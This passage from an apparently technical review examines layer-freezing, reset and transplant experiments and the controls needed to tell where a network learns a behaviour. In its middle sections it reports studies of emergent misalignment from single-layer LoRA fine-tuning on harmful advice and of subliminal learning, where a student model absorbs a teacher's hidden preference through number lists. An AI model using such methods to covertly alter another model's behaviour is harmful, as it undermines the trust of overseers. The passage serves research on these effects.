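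Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, tried both on the first layer of a 20-layer ResNet. Their method calculates each weight's contribution to the change in the loss by multiplying the weight's movement at each step by the gradient of the loss over the whole training set. The sum of these contributions over all weights and steps equals the total change in the loss. On CIFAR-10, the first layer's movements reduced the loss for a few hundred steps but raised it over training as a whole.

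Freezing the first layer at its random starting values did not change the network's performance. The layer no longer raised the loss, but the other layers, especially the next two, reduced it by less. Freezing the layer at the point in training where it had helped most did not improve performance either. The first layer therefore did learn something useful early on, but the network did not need it because the other layers could compensate.

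The result doesn't extend to every layer or network. Freezing the last layer of the same ResNet at its starting values improved both training and test loss over ten runs. In AllCNN, another image network, freezing the last layer made the loss worse, even though changes to that layer's parameters had also raised the loss in ordinary training. A layer's share of the change in loss is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of freezing it.

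Freezing layers at many different times can show how much training they need. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* describes such a design for a network that combines ordinary attention blocks with two blocks of another type, called KDA. Each run trains normally for s updates, then freezes the KDA blocks until update 1,500, with 24 values of s from 0 to 600. If the behaviour appears even with s = 0, the KDA blocks didn't need to learn. If it appears only when s is at least 200, they needed to learn, and 200 updates were enough. A second set of runs unfreezes the blocks after update 500 to test whether they can catch up. The run with s = 500 goes through the same procedure without any frozen updates, so it would show any disturbance from the procedure itself.

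Training in phases allows a similar test. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes a 22-layer French language model that benefited from a period of predicting the next token instead of filling in hidden ones. The researchers froze the lowest eight layers during that period in one run, to test whether the benefit depends on changes to those layers. In another run they froze the same layers during the following phase, to test whether the changes last without further updates. A third run froze seven middle layers during the next-token period, to check whether any loss of benefit is specific to the lowest layers or would follow from freezing any third of the network.

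The researchers froze layers by setting their gradients to zero. When a freeze starts partway through training, weight decay or momentum from earlier gradients can still change the weights. Comparing the weights at the start and end of the freeze is a simple way to check for this.

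## Freezing layers at pretrained values

In most of the experiments so far, the frozen weights were random or had been trained only on the task under study. Researchers also freeze layers from a model already trained on other data (a pretrained model), then train a few other weights on a new task. If the network succeeds, the pretrained layers may already contain what the task needs, with little left for the trainable weights to learn except how to use it. But the trainable weights may also have learned most of the task themselves, as they sometimes do when the frozen layers are random.

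To help distinguish these explanations, a second network can be trained with the same architecture and the same trainable weights, but with random values in its frozen layers. Anything this network also learns doesn't require pretraining, and the gap between the two networks measures what the pretrained values add for that trainable part.

### A language model's layers on pictures and proteins

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the pretrained attention and feed-forward weights of GPT-2, a 12-layer language model. They trained only a new input layer and output layer, the position embeddings, and the scales and shifts of layer normalisation, which together made up about 0.09% of the network. None of these trainable weights connects one position to another, so information could move between positions only through the frozen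 attention.

The seven tasks used data other than ordinary text. In bit memory, the network saw five strings of 1,000 bits and then had to restore one of them from a copy with about half its bits hidden. In bit XOR, it had to compare two short strings bit by bit, and in ListOps, it had to find the value of nested operations such as "the maximum of 4, 3 and the minimum of 2 and 3". The other tasks were recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), classifying CIFAR-10 photographs (presented in small patches in one task and pixel by pixel in another), and assigning proteins to one of 1,195 folds.

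| Task | Random | Random, rescaled | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 75.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% |
| MNIST | 91.7% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 61.7% | 56.5% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 36.1% | 33.1% | 38.6% |
| Protein folds | 9.3% | 11.0% | 12.7% |

The pretrained layers did better than the random ones on every task except XOR, which both networks solved. The middle column shows a further control, which rescaled the random weights to match the mean and standard deviation of GPT-2's weights in each layer. Rescaling made the random network worse on CIFAR-10, but it closed the whole gap on bit memory and most of it on MNIST and ListOps. On those three tasks, then, the original random network was behind mainly because its weights had an unsuitable scale. Lu and colleagues conclude from this control that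 better starting statistics can't account for the benefit of pretraining, which is right for CIFAR-10 but not for the other three tasks.

Much of the benefit wasn't specific to language. Layers pretrained on photographs, or just on the bit-memory task, also beat random layers on every task except XOR and protein folds.

The gap between the pretrained and random networks also depends on which weights are trained. On ListOps, the pretrained network was only four points ahead in the table, but when Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer, the pretrained network scored 33% and the random one 17%. Training more weights helped the random network much more, so a small gap may mean only that the trainable part could make up for what the random layers lacked. Adding layers also narrowed the gap. With the output layer and the normalisation parameters trainable, two pretrained layers scored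 36% and two random layers 16%, while six layers scored 38% and 35%.

### Tuning the learning rate reverses the ranking

Lu and colleagues also reported that their frozen network performed about as well as a transformer trained in full on each task. They used a learning rate of 0.001 for almost every task, and apparently one seed per variant. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, using learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and three seeds. They chose the best rate for each variant on separate validation data.

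| Task | Frozen, random | Frozen, pretrained | All trained, random start | All trained, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.9% | 46.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 67.8% |

Full training now beat freezing on all four tasks, by a wide margin on all but MNIST. The original learning rate of 0.001 was just below the point where the fully trainable networks' performance collapsed, while the frozen networks tolerated it. On ListOps, the variants ranked in a different order at each rate that Rothermel and colleagues tried between 0.00001 and 0.001.

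Pretrained frozen layers still outperformed random ones, but the margin changed a great deal. On MNIST it shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5, and on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10 it grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. Other details of training also differed between the two studies, so the learning rate may not explain all of the change. The ListOps scores aren't comparable, because the original code cut long inputs short and dropped the closing brackets, which made some problems impossible to solve.

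So GPT-2's layers contain something useful for these tasks, but changing them still improved the networks. A researcher with only the results at 0.001 would have concluded that those layers needed no further training.

### Frozen layers from Gemma 4

In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) applied the method to a much larger model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. The experiments used six of its 60 layers, whose 2.9 billion weights stayed frozen, and trained an interface of at most a few million weights to pass data in and read answers out. The tasks included copying a string of bits, adding binary numbers, and predicting the next state of Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which each new bit depends on two neighbouring bits.

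The measure was per-bit error, the share of output bits that the network got wrong, on inputs of length 30. Guessing gives an error of 0.5.

| Task | Frozen Gemma, mean (runs) | Random network, first seed | Random network, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.181 (6) | 0.283 | 0.308 |
| Addition | 0.209 (3) | 0.380 | 0.379 |
| Rule 90 | 0.252 (2) | 0.474 | 0.493 |

Even the pretrained network got nearly one bit in five wrong when copying. Part of the reason may be that testing at length 30 also measures how well a network generalises to inputs longer than those it was trained on. On Rule 90, for example, training used inputs up to length 20. At that length, frozen Gemma's error was 0.0002, while the random network's was above 0.45.

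Bektursun ran the random network with only two seeds, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run. Still, results from the two seeds differ little compared with the gaps between the random and pretrained networks, so chance is unlikely to explain those gaps. A bigger problem is that the random network's architecture differs from Gemma's. Gemma doesn't divide its attention scores by the square root of the head's dimension, and with random weights this makes each head attend almost entirely to one position. Bektursun therefore used a random network in the style of GPT-2, with Gemma's width and number of heads but the usual division. This avoids an unfairly bad control, but the gaps now reflect differences in architecture as well as pretraining. Bektursun also used one learning rate for all these runs and doesn't report a random network rescaled to match Gemma's weights, although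 the GPT-2 experiments had shown that learning rate and rescaling can both change the result.

Frozen Gemma did best on associative recall, in which the network has to find an item in a list and output the one after it. Its error was about 0.05 over two runs. Bektursun did not test a random frozen network on this task, but compared Gemma with a small transformer trained from scratch, which had an error of 0.44 and had learned the task only for very short lists. Frozen Gemma did better than this small transformer, but random frozen layers might also have done well, as they did on Zhong and Andreas's needle task.

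On some tasks the pretrained layers hurt performance. On copying, the small transformer's error was about a third of the best frozen Gemma's (0.068 against 0.193), and on bracket matching it was a twenty-fifth of frozen Gemma's. An LSTM was slightly better than frozen Gemma at addition.

The gap between pretrained and random layers also varied widely in simulated robot tasks. In one task with cubes, a single pretrained Gemma layer averaged 60% success over three runs, two of which did very well while the third fell to zero. A random layer stayed below 1%. In another manipulation task, the pretrained layer reached 97% and the random one 87%.

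### What the layers encoded and what the embeddings adapted

Trainable embeddings can adapt to the new task, which makes it harder to tell what a model learned in pretraining. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, measured the size of this effect for semantic roles (who did what to whom). They pretrained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, then gave them questions about a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?", and had them mark where the answer began and ended.

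In the first comparison, the researchers froze the layers and trained the token embeddings and a small output layer. In the second, they also froze every embedding except the one for the token separating the question from the sentence, because the models had never seen that token used as a separator. Each condition had a randomly initialised counterpart and was run with five seeds. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

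| Weights in the layers | Random, embeddings trained | Pretrained, embeddings trained | Random, embeddings frozen | Pretrained, embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 27.4 | 27.9 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 27.8 | 30.5 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 28.0 | 31.6 |

Pretraining added 12 to 19 points when the embeddings were trainable. When they were frozen, it added about 3 or 4 points in the two larger models and had no detectable effect in the two smaller ones. Griffiths and Musolesi infer that the 12-to-19-point gain came from both knowledge in the pretrained layers and adaptation by the embeddings. They suggest that the smaller models may also have failed because a single trainable token couldn't carry enough information about the task.

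But the two contributions aren't additive. Training the embeddings raised the score by about 12 or 13 points when the layers were pretrained, and by nothing when the layers were random. So neither the trained embeddings nor the pretrained layers can have produced the improvement alone, and, as in the two-weight network, there is no unique way to divide the gain between them. The random twin also appears to have started with random embeddings, so some of the benefit may come from what the pretrained embeddings already contained.

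Full fine-tuning, which continues training every weight, scored between 44.6 and 65.8. In the largest model, it scored 21 points higher than the version with frozen layers and trainable embeddings. Much of a fine-tuned model's ability to handle semantic roles therefore depends on changes to the layers that were frozen in that version.

### Memorising new text with frozen attention

Researchers can also use a pretrained model to test which parts need to change when it learns something new. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training a partly trained checkpoint of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, on its original data with new passages inserted. They prompted it with pieces of each passage and recorded the longest continuation it could reproduce word for word.

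One model had only its feed-forward layers trained, another only its attention weights, and a third all of its weights. When each passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model with frozen attention weights memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the model with nothing frozen. When each passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples, neither partly frozen model could memorise a passage.

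Huang and colleagues conclude that the attention patterns learned in ordinary language modelling are largely reusable, provided the passage appears often enough, and that the feed-forward layers are "strictly necessary". The first conclusion is well supported, but some of the 40 tokens may not have been newly learned. In a related analysis of fully trained models, a control model that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens. The measure also doesn't capture any loss of old abilities.

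The Pythia experiment does not show that feed-forward layers are "strictly necessary" for memorisation. These layers hold 35% of Pythia's weights and attention holds 17%, so the model with frozen feed-forward layers had only half as many trainable weights as the one with frozen attention. The embeddings, which might have stored some of the text, were frozen in both runs. Dong and colleagues' networks, which had trainable embeddings, memorised a good deal with their feed-forward layers frozen.

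The results at the lower frequency also cast doubt on whether training the feed-forward layers is necessary. Both partly frozen models failed at that frequency, so by the same reasoning training attention would be necessary too, yet more frequent repetition removed the need to train it. Still more repetition might do the same for the feed-forward layers. A fairer test would compare the attention-only model with a control that trains a random half of the feed-forward weights, to match the number of trained parameters, and would repeat the passages more often in both runs. If the attention-only model still memorised nothing, the case that feed-forward layers are needed for this kind of learning would be much stronger.

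### When one trainable layer is enough

Some recent fine-tuning experiments freeze nearly the whole model. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction made of two thin matrices, B and A. At rank one, B is a single column and A a single row, so the layer's output for an input x becomes

Wx + B(A·x).

The adapter can only add more or less of one fixed direction, B, to what the layer already computes.

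Training an adapter in a single layer, with the pretrained weights frozen, can change a model's behaviour broadly. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful material, such as insecure code, sometimes makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports this effect from a rank-one adapter on one feed-forward matrix in layer 24 of the 48-layer Qwen-14B. After training on bad advice about extreme sports, medicine or finance, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 9.5%, 16% and 21.5% of the time, respectively. With full fine-tuning, the same model did so up to 36% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reports the effect in a larger Qwen model with LoRA in a single layer.

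A single direction can't hold the content of all those answers. As with the edits to Alpaca, the adapter probably only redirected abilities the pretrained model already had.

A second example is subliminal learning, in which a "student" model is fine-tuned on lists of numbers written by a "teacher" model that prefers, say, cats. The student picks up the preference, although the lists never mention cats. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that fine-tuning a single early layer of the student was enough to transfer the preference. They trace the effect to the 5 to 18% of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. When they left those tokens out of the training signal, the preference mostly failed to transfer.

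Restricting training may even create the behaviour. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that subliminal learning was usually absent under full fine-tuning, but strong with LoRA or with penalties on how far the model could change. In such a case, producing the behaviour by training a single layer would seem to show where it is learned, even though ordinary training doesn't produce it in any layer. But *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports the effect at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning with suitable training settings, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also obtained it with every weight trainable. The results may again differ because of how well each side tuned its comparison. There is less doubt that emergent misalignment occurs under full fine-tuning, since it appeared in both models tested, though more weakly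 in Gemma than in Qwen.

### Why several layers can each be enough

In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) approximate the effect of a small training update on the student's preference. They multiply each weight's change by the rate at which the preference grows with that weight, then add up the results. Grouping the weights by layer gives a sum with one term per layer. Several terms can be positive at once, and any one of them may be able to grow large enough to produce the behaviour if the others are held at zero.

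For example, suppose three layers contribute to a score that has to rise from 0 to 6:

score = 10a₁ + a₂ + a₃,

where each a is a trainable weight starting at 0 and the loss is ½(6 − score)². Layer 1 has ten times as much leverage as the others. Because its weight also receives a gradient ten times as large, it contributes a hundred times as much under gradient flow.

| Run | From layer 1 | From layer 2 | From layer 3 | Score |
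|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Only layer 1 trained | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Only layer 2 trained | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Only layer 3 trained | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary training, then layer 1 reset | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary training, then layer 2 reset | 5.88 | 0 | 0.06 | 5.94 |

Training any one layer alone is enough to produce the behaviour, even layer 2 or layer 3, which each contribute only 1% in ordinary training. A researcher who tested only layer 2 and concluded that the behaviour is learned there would be almost entirely wrong.

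Training layer 2 alone requires either about 100 times the training time or about 100 times the learning rate of ordinary training. The single adapter in Qwen-14B also needed a higher learning rate and a larger scaling factor than usual. The single-layer result therefore came from conditions chosen to make one layer sufficient, though this doesn't show that layer 24 contributes little in full fine-tuning.

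Even within one layer, more than one change can be enough to produce a behaviour. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied models with rank-one adapters on nine layers and looked for the directions associated with misalignment. In a forum post on the same work, they compare the direction B from the single-adapter model with the average difference between activations for misaligned and aligned answers at the same layer. Adding either direction makes the model misaligned, but the two are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.04.

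Switching off parts of a finished adapter, a form of reset test, gives better evidence of location than training one layer alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes such a test on models whose default instructions included the name "Qwen". Most of the transferred preference remained when the adapters were active only at that word, and very little remained when they were active everywhere else. The effect at that word was concentrated in the early feed-forward layers, which fits the finding that one early layer can be enough.

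However, a student may not always learn the preference in early layers. *Subliminal Steering* gave the teacher its preference by adding a fixed vector to its activations over a range of layers, then measured how closely the changes in the student's activations matched that vector at each layer. When the teacher's range started at a later layer, the closest match in the student moved to later layers too.

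## How the trainable parts make up for the frozen ones, and how to detect it

The experiments described so far contain four kinds of compensation:

- Re-encoding: training changes the vectors that reach the frozen layers, so that the same weights compute something new. Trained embeddings do this in a random transformer.
- Selection: the frozen layers supply many random features, and training amplifies, inverts or silences them, as it did with γ and β in the random ResNets.
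- Takeover: another layer learns the job that the frozen layer would have learned.
- A change of algorithm: the network reaches the same answers by a different calculation, such as the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock.

These can occur together. When uniform attention led to the Pizza algorithm, for example, the feed-forward layer also took over a step from attention.

The most direct evidence of takeover comes from *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*. Its small test networks had two ordinary attention layers and two KDA layers, which compress everything read so far into a fixed-size memory. The task was to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 blank tokens. The researchers scored each layer using two inputs that differed in one digit. They ran the network on one input, replaced the layer's output at the answer position with its output from the other input, and measured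 how much the preference for the correct digit fell.

In ordinary training, the KDA layers did most of the copying. When the researchers froze them partway through, the attention layers' scores rose sharply at once. The attention layers' gradients gradually grew to about ten times their size in the unfrozen run. A gradual rise makes sense because both runs have the same error at the moment of the freeze. After that, the KDA layers keep reducing the error in the unfrozen run, which leaves less for the attention layers to learn from.

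The attention layers sometimes kept the copying they had taken over during the freeze. If the freeze began before about step 125, their scores rose further once the KDA layers could train again, but if it began later, their scores fell back. Attention also did more of the copying when the data had a larger share of long gaps, even without a freeze. The same architecture can therefore divide copying between its layers in different ways.

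### Self-repair needs no training

Finished networks can also make up for a missing part, but this self-repair works differently from compensation during training. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied self-repair in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in writing that name to the output. Disabling them reduced the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

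The backup heads responded differently because their inputs changed, while all weights stayed the same. When Gong and colleagues held those heads' outputs at their pre-ablation values, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the repair depended on those heads.

Unlike self-repair, compensation takes training steps and changes weights. When Li and colleagues held a quarter of a model's attention patterns fixed at the end of training, only self-repair could limit the damage. Doing so earlier left time for compensation, which removed most of the damage.

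A fully dormant backup looks exactly like an irrelevant head until the main heads are gone, so Gong and colleagues measure the damage from disabling each head both with the main heads present and with them removed. Heads that cause more damage when the main heads are missing are probably backups. Ranking heads by this increase identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67.

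A similar comparison could show whether trainable layers make up for frozen ones. If disabling a trainable layer does far more damage in the partly frozen network than in the ordinary one, that layer has probably taken over some of the frozen layers' function. The evidence would be weaker than in GPT-2, because the two networks would differ in all their trained weights, not just in whether three heads are present.

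### Isolated and exposed frozen parts

An experimenter can block re-encoding by cutting every path from the trainable weights into the frozen part. *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) compares frozen parts isolated in this way with exposed ones, whose inputs training can still change. Aguilar's aim is to teach a trained network a new task without losing the old one, but accuracy on the old task also shows how well the frozen units still work.

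The first experiments used VGG-8, a small image network that had learned to classify photographs from CIFAR-100 and then had to learn to recognise house-number digits. Aguilar froze 40% or 70% of its units, called the core. In the isolated version, Aguilar also cut the connections from the trainable units into the core, but kept those from the core to the trainable units, so the trainable units could still use the core's features.

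One way of choosing the core was a score called removal-value. A unit's capacity, c, is the size of its outgoing weights multiplied by its typical activation. In a layer of N units with total capacity E, the score is

N·c/(E − c),

which roughly compares the unit's capacity with the average of the others. The alternatives were an earlier selection rule called DEFT and a random choice. The table gives accuracy on the old task with 70% of the units frozen, averaged over 20 transfers.

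| Choice of core | Exposed | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| DEFT | 5.1% | 52.1% |
| Removal-value | 5.6% | 57.3% |

All six versions learned the new task about equally well, with 80% to 82% accuracy. The old task had 20 classes in each transfer, so guessing would give 5%. So with an exposed core, the network lost the old task almost completely, even though 70% of its units kept all their incoming weights. Isolation prevented this loss for the two selected cores but not for the random one, presumably because cutting the connections removed inputs that the randomly chosen units needed.

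With only 40% of the units frozen, the isolated removal-value core kept 18.5% accuracy, less than the 32.6% kept by training the whole network at a twentieth of the learning rate. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between isolated and exposed cores, because both used the same learning rate.

In an experiment meant to locate a behaviour, isolating the frozen units by cutting connections would make a success easier to interpret, because they would still compute the same function of the original input. But selection and takeover would remain possible. Cutting connections also changes the architecture, so the right comparison would be ordinary training of the network with those connections already cut.

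Layers are much harder to isolate in a transformer, because each one reads from a residual stream that other layers write to. Aguilar trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B on 150 invented facts, at a learning rate high enough to cause severe forgetting. Old-task accuracy is the lowest of the model's scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing gives about 0.25.

| Frozen during fine-tuning | Old-task accuracy | New facts learned |
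|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.577 | |
| Nothing | 0.263 | 98.8% |
| All attention | 0.356 | 99.0% |
| All attention, 35.2% of feed-forward weights at random | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| All attention, 35.2% of feed-forward weights by drift-value | 0.502 | 99.0% |

Freezing all the attention weights prevented less than a third of the loss. The frozen heads still received vectors that the trainable feed-forward layers had changed.

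Aguilar also traced the source of such changes in runs with a frozen core of feed-forward units and trainable attention. Attention accounted for about 49% of the change in the frozen units' inputs, and the trainable feed-forward units for 27%. Another 24% came from other frozen units, which passed on changes in their own inputs even though their weights had stayed the same.

Drift-value, used in the last row of the table, estimates how much a small change to a weight would disturb the network's later calculations. For the weight from input j to output i it is

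rᵢ²·(mean of xⱼ²),

where xⱼ is the input and rᵢ measures how strongly output i affects what follows. Freezing the weights with the highest values beat freezing the same number at random in all nine seeds. A standard gradient-based score did about as well, at 0.511, so the experiment supports choosing the weights carefully more than it supports this particular formula.

Partly isolating a frozen core from the trainable parts did little to preserve accuracy in a transformer. Aguilar trained DINOv3, an image model, to recognise three-dimensional shapes. Its accuracy on images was originally 72.8%. With a frozen DEFT core, this fell to 3.0%, or to 4.4% when Aguilar cut the trainable feed-forward connections into the core. But frozen parts can be exposed to trainable ones without a large loss. Freezing the whole original network and training extra feed-forward units kept accuracy at 72.5%, even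 though those units also write to the residual stream.

### Freezing each part in turn

Reciprocal freezing divides the network into two parts, A and B, and runs the experiment in both directions. There are four possible outcomes.

| | A frozen, B trained: behaviour emerges | A frozen, B trained: behaviour fails |
|---|---|---|
| B frozen, A trained: behaviour emerges | learning in either part is enough | only learning in A is enough |
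| B frozen, A trained: behaviour fails | only learning in B is enough | neither is enough alone in these runs |

The second run tests whether B could also have learned a behaviour that emerges when A trains. The top-left outcome shows that it could, so the first run alone is not enough to credit the behaviour to A. The bottom-right outcome may mean that both parts have to learn, or that the two runs failed for separate reasons, such as poor frozen values in one and too few trainable weights in the other.

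None of the outcomes shows how much each part learns when all of them are trained. If the two-weight network starts with a at 1 and b at 0, training b alone succeeds and training a alone fails. Yet ordinary training changes both weights, and resetting a to 1 afterwards lowers the output from 2 to 1.25.

The outcome can also change with the data. In the Pythia experiment of Huang and colleagues, both runs failed on rarely repeated passages, but training the feed-forward layers alone was enough for more frequent ones. Results from a single set of conditions would not have shown this difference.

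### Controls for size, chance, width and tuning

Four further controls deal with explanations that have nothing to do with where the behaviour is learned.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-matched run | the number of trainable weights explains the result | whether those weights do this job in ordinary training |
| Several random draws of the frozen values | one lucky or unlucky draw explains the result | frozen values of another kind, such as a different scale |
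| Width sweep | the network was too narrow | whether ordinary training divides the work in the same way at each width |
| Separate tuning for each condition | the training settings favoured one condition | solutions that none of the settings reached |

A parameter-matched control needs carefully chosen comparison weights. Training random weights in each filter was a good control for γ and β because it spread the same number of trainable weights over the same filters. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* reports a similar check on its French language model. With nothing frozen, the final score was 61.6%. Freezing the lowest eight layers during the next-token phase reduced it to 59.3%, while freezing seven middle layers reduced it only to 61.2%. Freezing just any third of the network therefore wouldn't cause the larger drop.

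In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2026), simulated robots learned to walk, wiggle and bob in turn, and one group of neurons changed little from one behaviour to the next. Freezing this stable group while a robot learned its next behaviour did less harm than freezing an equally large group of more changeable neurons, but disabling the stable group did more harm than disabling the changeable one.

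The combination is informative because a useless group could be disabled or frozen without harm. The robots evidently used the stable neurons but had less need to retrain them. However, the researchers had chosen those neurons for their stability, so freezing them was always likely to prevent less learning. Comparing equal numbers of neurons doesn't control for how much each group would have changed.

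If a freeze succeeds with ten different sets of random values, this shows that success is common, but not that almost any random values would work. Even if the true failure rate were 26%, ten successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

A width sweep can reveal a shortage of capacity, as it did for random transformers, which failed at width 16 and succeeded at 1,024. But Zhang and colleagues found that widening also changes how much the ordinary network relies on each layer, so success at a large width may be weak evidence about a narrow network.

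Hyperparameter tuning can affect a comparison as much as freezing does. In Aguilar's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a LoRA adapter learned only 16% of the new facts at a learning rate of 0.0005 but 99% at 0.0001. It also kept more old-task accuracy at the lower rate (0.513 versus about 0.24). Testing only the higher rate would have made the adapter look unable to learn the facts.

### Resetting, re-randomising and transplanting

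A reset test on the ordinary network checks whether the finished network depends on what one part learned, which the freezing controls can't do. It can still make an irrelevant change look important.

Measuring how far a layer's weights moved during training can't replace resetting the layer and measuring the damage. Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between the two in their digit classifier. A layer also doesn't necessarily become steadily more useful as training continues. In some ResNet-50 networks, resetting a layer to its values after the first pass through the data did more harm than resetting it to its random starting values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early training made large changes that later training partly undid.

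The effect of resetting several layers to their starting values at once depends on which layers they are. Resetting all the later layers of a digit classifier ruined it, but resetting alternate layers, about half the total, did little harm. Testing layers one at a time therefore doesn't show which combinations the network can do without.

*What Survives the Reset* combines re-randomising with its opposite, transplanting. The researchers first trained a 12-layer language model, the donor, on English text. They then gave it fresh embeddings and a fresh output layer and trained it on different English text, where it did much better than a network starting from random weights. To find where this head start came from, they copied parts of the donor into a random network, or re-randomised the same parts in the donor, before the second round of training. The table gives the share of the head start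 that remained after 30 million words.

| Parts of the donor | Copied into a random network | Re-randomised in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Six heads of the induction circuit | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and the six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The random heads show that it matters which heads are used, not just how many. But the benefit can't be divided between the first layer and the heads. Copied separately, they provide 14% and 15% of it, a total of 29%, but copied together they provide 79%. With re-randomising, the sum of the separate effects is too large instead of too small. Re-randomising the first layer removes 70% of the benefit and re-randomising the heads removes 41%, a total of 111%, but re-randomising both removes only 94%.

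This is because the heads depend on a constant vector that the first layer writes to the residual stream, and neither does much without the other. The researchers also built a version of the circuit by hand, without copying any of the donor's weights, and it provided the whole head start. The benefit therefore came from what the circuit does, not from other knowledge stored in its weights.

Transplants can fail for the same reason. In the French model, copying the low layers from a network that had gone through the next-token phase into one that had skipped it produced worse representations than either original had, because the other layers had adapted to different low layers. Freezing had shown that learning in the low layers mattered, but the transplant could not isolate the benefit of that learning afterwards.

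Swapping layers between the original and fine-tuned models in both directions can test separately whether a set of layers removes an effect and whether it produces one. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes such swaps in two language models, Apertus and OLMo 2, whose judgements of whether a text was written by a person or an AI had changed after fine-tuning. When the texts were chats, putting the first four original layers in OLMo 2, or the first eight in Apertus, under the fine-tuned upper layers removed all or most of the change. In the reverse swap, putting the first eight fine-tuned layers under the original upper layers did not produce the change in either model, but putting in the first 16 did.

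### Comparing the mechanisms

Of these designs, only comparing the internal workings of the ordinary and partly frozen networks can reveal a change of algorithm, since networks with equal accuracy may use different methods. The comparison has to allow for differences between ordinary runs.

*What Survives the Reset* shows how much ordinary training runs can differ. The researchers trained the same random starting layers three times, changing the embeddings, the tokenizer and the order of the data. The three networks formed induction heads in 12 different places, none shared by all three. Finding a partly frozen network's induction head in a different layer from an ordinary network's is therefore not by itself evidence of compensation. Researchers need to compare what the heads do, and to include several ordinary runs to measure normal variation.

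### Two networks that train side by side

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, train every block and vary the data each one learns from, which avoids freezing. They study shortcuts, rules that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. In one experiment, almost every CIFAR-10 training picture had a handwritten digit blended strongly into the corner that matched the picture's class. Networks learned to read the digit and then did badly on pictures where it was random. ResNet-18 misclassified 25.3% of such pictures, compared with 4.3% when trained on clean data, where the digit did not indicate the class.

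The method divides a network into six blocks and chooses a set of them, A, to learn from the skewed data:

1. Start two networks with identical weights.
2. At each step, take a clean batch of pictures and make a skewed copy of it.
3. Update the first network on the clean batch and the second on the skewed one.
4. Copy every block outside A from the first network into the second.

In the second network, the blocks in A have learned only from skewed data and the others only from clean data. All the blocks have trained for the same number of steps, and those in A have adapted to their clean neighbours. No block keeps its random initial values, and every run has the same number of trainable weights.

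Write e(skewed) and e(clean) for the error rates of networks trained wholly on one kind of data, and e(mixed) for that of the second network. All are measured on clean test pictures. The damage from the shortcut then splits into two terms:

e(skewed) − e(clean) = [e(skewed) − e(mixed)] + [e(mixed) − e(clean)].

The first term is how much damage disappears when the blocks outside A learn from clean data instead. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this the contribution of those blocks to encoding the shortcut. Swapping the two datasets gives a second measure, forgetting, which is how much damage remains when the blocks outside A learn from skewed data and the blocks in A learn from clean data.

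Each single-block test puts the other five blocks in A. The table gives the largest single-block share of the damage and the sum of all six shares for each of four fine-tuned image networks.

| Network | Encoding, largest block | Encoding, sum | Forgetting, largest block | Forgetting, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 49% | 151% | 1% | 3% |
| ResNet-18 | 66% | 144% | 5% | 11% |
| VGG-11 | 53% | 108% | 10% | 21% |
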